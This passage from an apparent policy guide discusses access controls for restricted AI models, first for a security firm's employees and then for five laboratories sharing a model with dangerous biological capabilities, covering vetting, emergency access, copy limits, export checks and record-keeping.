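Admitting only 40 people saves about 133 hours of paperwork in the first year, or 50 minutes for each of the 160 people left out. Anyone who needs the model for even one job would probably lose more than 50 minutes by going without it. Saving paperwork is therefore a good reason to exclude people only if they have no use for the model.

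The lower risk of sharing is a better reason for a short list, but it depends on how the other 160 employees respond to being left out. If their requests to borrow a login make each of the 40 approved users five times as likely to lend one, the monthly chance of sharing rises to 18%, the same as if the firm had admitted everyone. The short list would still be somewhat safer, because lending to an employee the firm already knows is less dangerous than lending to an outsider.

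The firm should start with the 40 and add others when a job requires it. If 30 more people need the model during the year, vetting them takes another 15 hours. The firm would then have 70 users, which is within a limit like the 75 that Anthropic allows in its Red Team tier.

Firms need a faster way to grant access in an emergency. Suppose a client reports an attack at two in the morning and the best person to help isn't on the list. If the provider has agreed in advance, the duty manager could give that employee a named account and a spare hardware key for 72 hours, to use only on that client's systems. The provider and the firm's head of security would receive an automatic notice, and the half-hour check would follow on the next working day.

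The firm should not require a second person to approve every session. If 40 people each start two sessions a day and each approval takes two minutes, the firm spends about 587 hours on approvals over 220 working days, nearly 18 times as long as it takes to vet and review the same people. An approver who sees 80 requests a day will soon stop reading them. Checking the logs for unusual use should catch most of the same problems.

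The amnesty would cover a first loan to another employee. If the borrower was an outsider, the provider should still suspend the account until it knows what that person did, but the firm could promise not to dismiss an employee who reported the loan promptly.

The controls are too weak if a quarterly review finds that people who left months ago still have working accounts. They may be too strict if the 40 spend their days running colleagues' prompts. They may also be too strict if duty managers use the emergency route every week, which suggests that ordinary approval is too slow or the list too short.

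The firm and the provider need:

- named accounts with single sign-on and a hardware key for each user
- access for particular jobs, ending when the job ends, with the names of any contractors
- a quarterly comparison of the register with the staff list and current jobs
- a year's record of which account used the model, when and how much
- the text of requests for 90 days, held by the firm because it contains clients' code

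### Five laboratories holding a dangerous biological model

Suppose five laboratories each hold the weights of a model that could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Nothing comparable is freely available, and nobody could undo a leak.

A control that costs $20,000 a year breaks even against a $1 billion disaster if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by one in 50,000. Nobody can estimate a change that small, so with harm on this scale the calculation could justify almost any control. The decision here has to rest mostly on how the control compares with lighter ones.

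The consortium should start by cutting the number of copies from five to one. If each of the five laboratories has an independent 1% chance of leaking its copy in a year (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak over three years is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. With a single copy, it is about 3%. One laboratory should keep the weights, and the other four must delete their copies and work with the weights remotely. The risk will fall by less than these figures suggest if any stray copies remain.

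Someone must then check what leaves the host's computers. If each laboratory has eight researchers, the consortium has 40. UK Biobank has one checker for about 60 researchers, and at that ratio the consortium would need about two-thirds of a full-time post. Since model files are harder to check, it should budget for at least one full-time post, and it should train two people so that one can cover the other's holidays.

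With only one host, a fault there stops work at all five laboratories, and the host could favour its own researchers. The consortium can keep an encrypted backup elsewhere and split the decryption key between two laboratory heads, so that neither can open the backup alone. It should also agree in advance that the host may suspend one account or one laboratory without shutting out everyone else, and that someone outside the host will hear complaints about unfair treatment.

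The consortium should not ban students and visitors. Doctoral students often do much of the daily work, and a ban would tempt their supervisors to lend them a login. A student with a named account who can run approved analyses, but can't export files or open the weights, poses little more risk than a vetted postdoc.

A new colleague should be able to get that kind of account within two business days, once the provider has checked their identity and affiliation. During an outbreak, the heads of two laboratories could jointly approve a supervised session on the same day, after checking the person's identity. No fast route should provide a copy of the weights.

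An amnesty is harder to justify here. The consortium would most want to hear about a stray copy within hours, while there may still be time to stop it spreading, but careless copying is also what it most needs to deter. A reasonable compromise is to promise that anyone who promptly reports their own stray copy will keep their job and their place on the project. For a while, they would lose direct access to the weights and do their analyses through a colleague or under supervision. Some people would still stay silent to avoid this, but letting those who report a copy handle the weights again immediately would be hard to defend.

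The controls are too weak if a single unregistered copy is found on a laptop, whether or not anyone has misused it. They are too strict if results wait more than a week for checking, or if a laboratory starts training its own substitute to avoid the queue. The consortium should repeat the test for restricting the model whenever a comparable one becomes freely available, since most of these controls may then protect little.

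The consortium needs:

- one working copy of the weights and one encrypted backup, both in the register
- approval from two laboratories before anyone moves or copies the weights
- named accounts, with identity checks by the provider and an end date for each person
- a check on every file that leaves, with a daily limit on size
- a yearly inspection by someone from outside the host laboratory
- a record of every copy, export and deletion, kept for five years after the last known copy is gone
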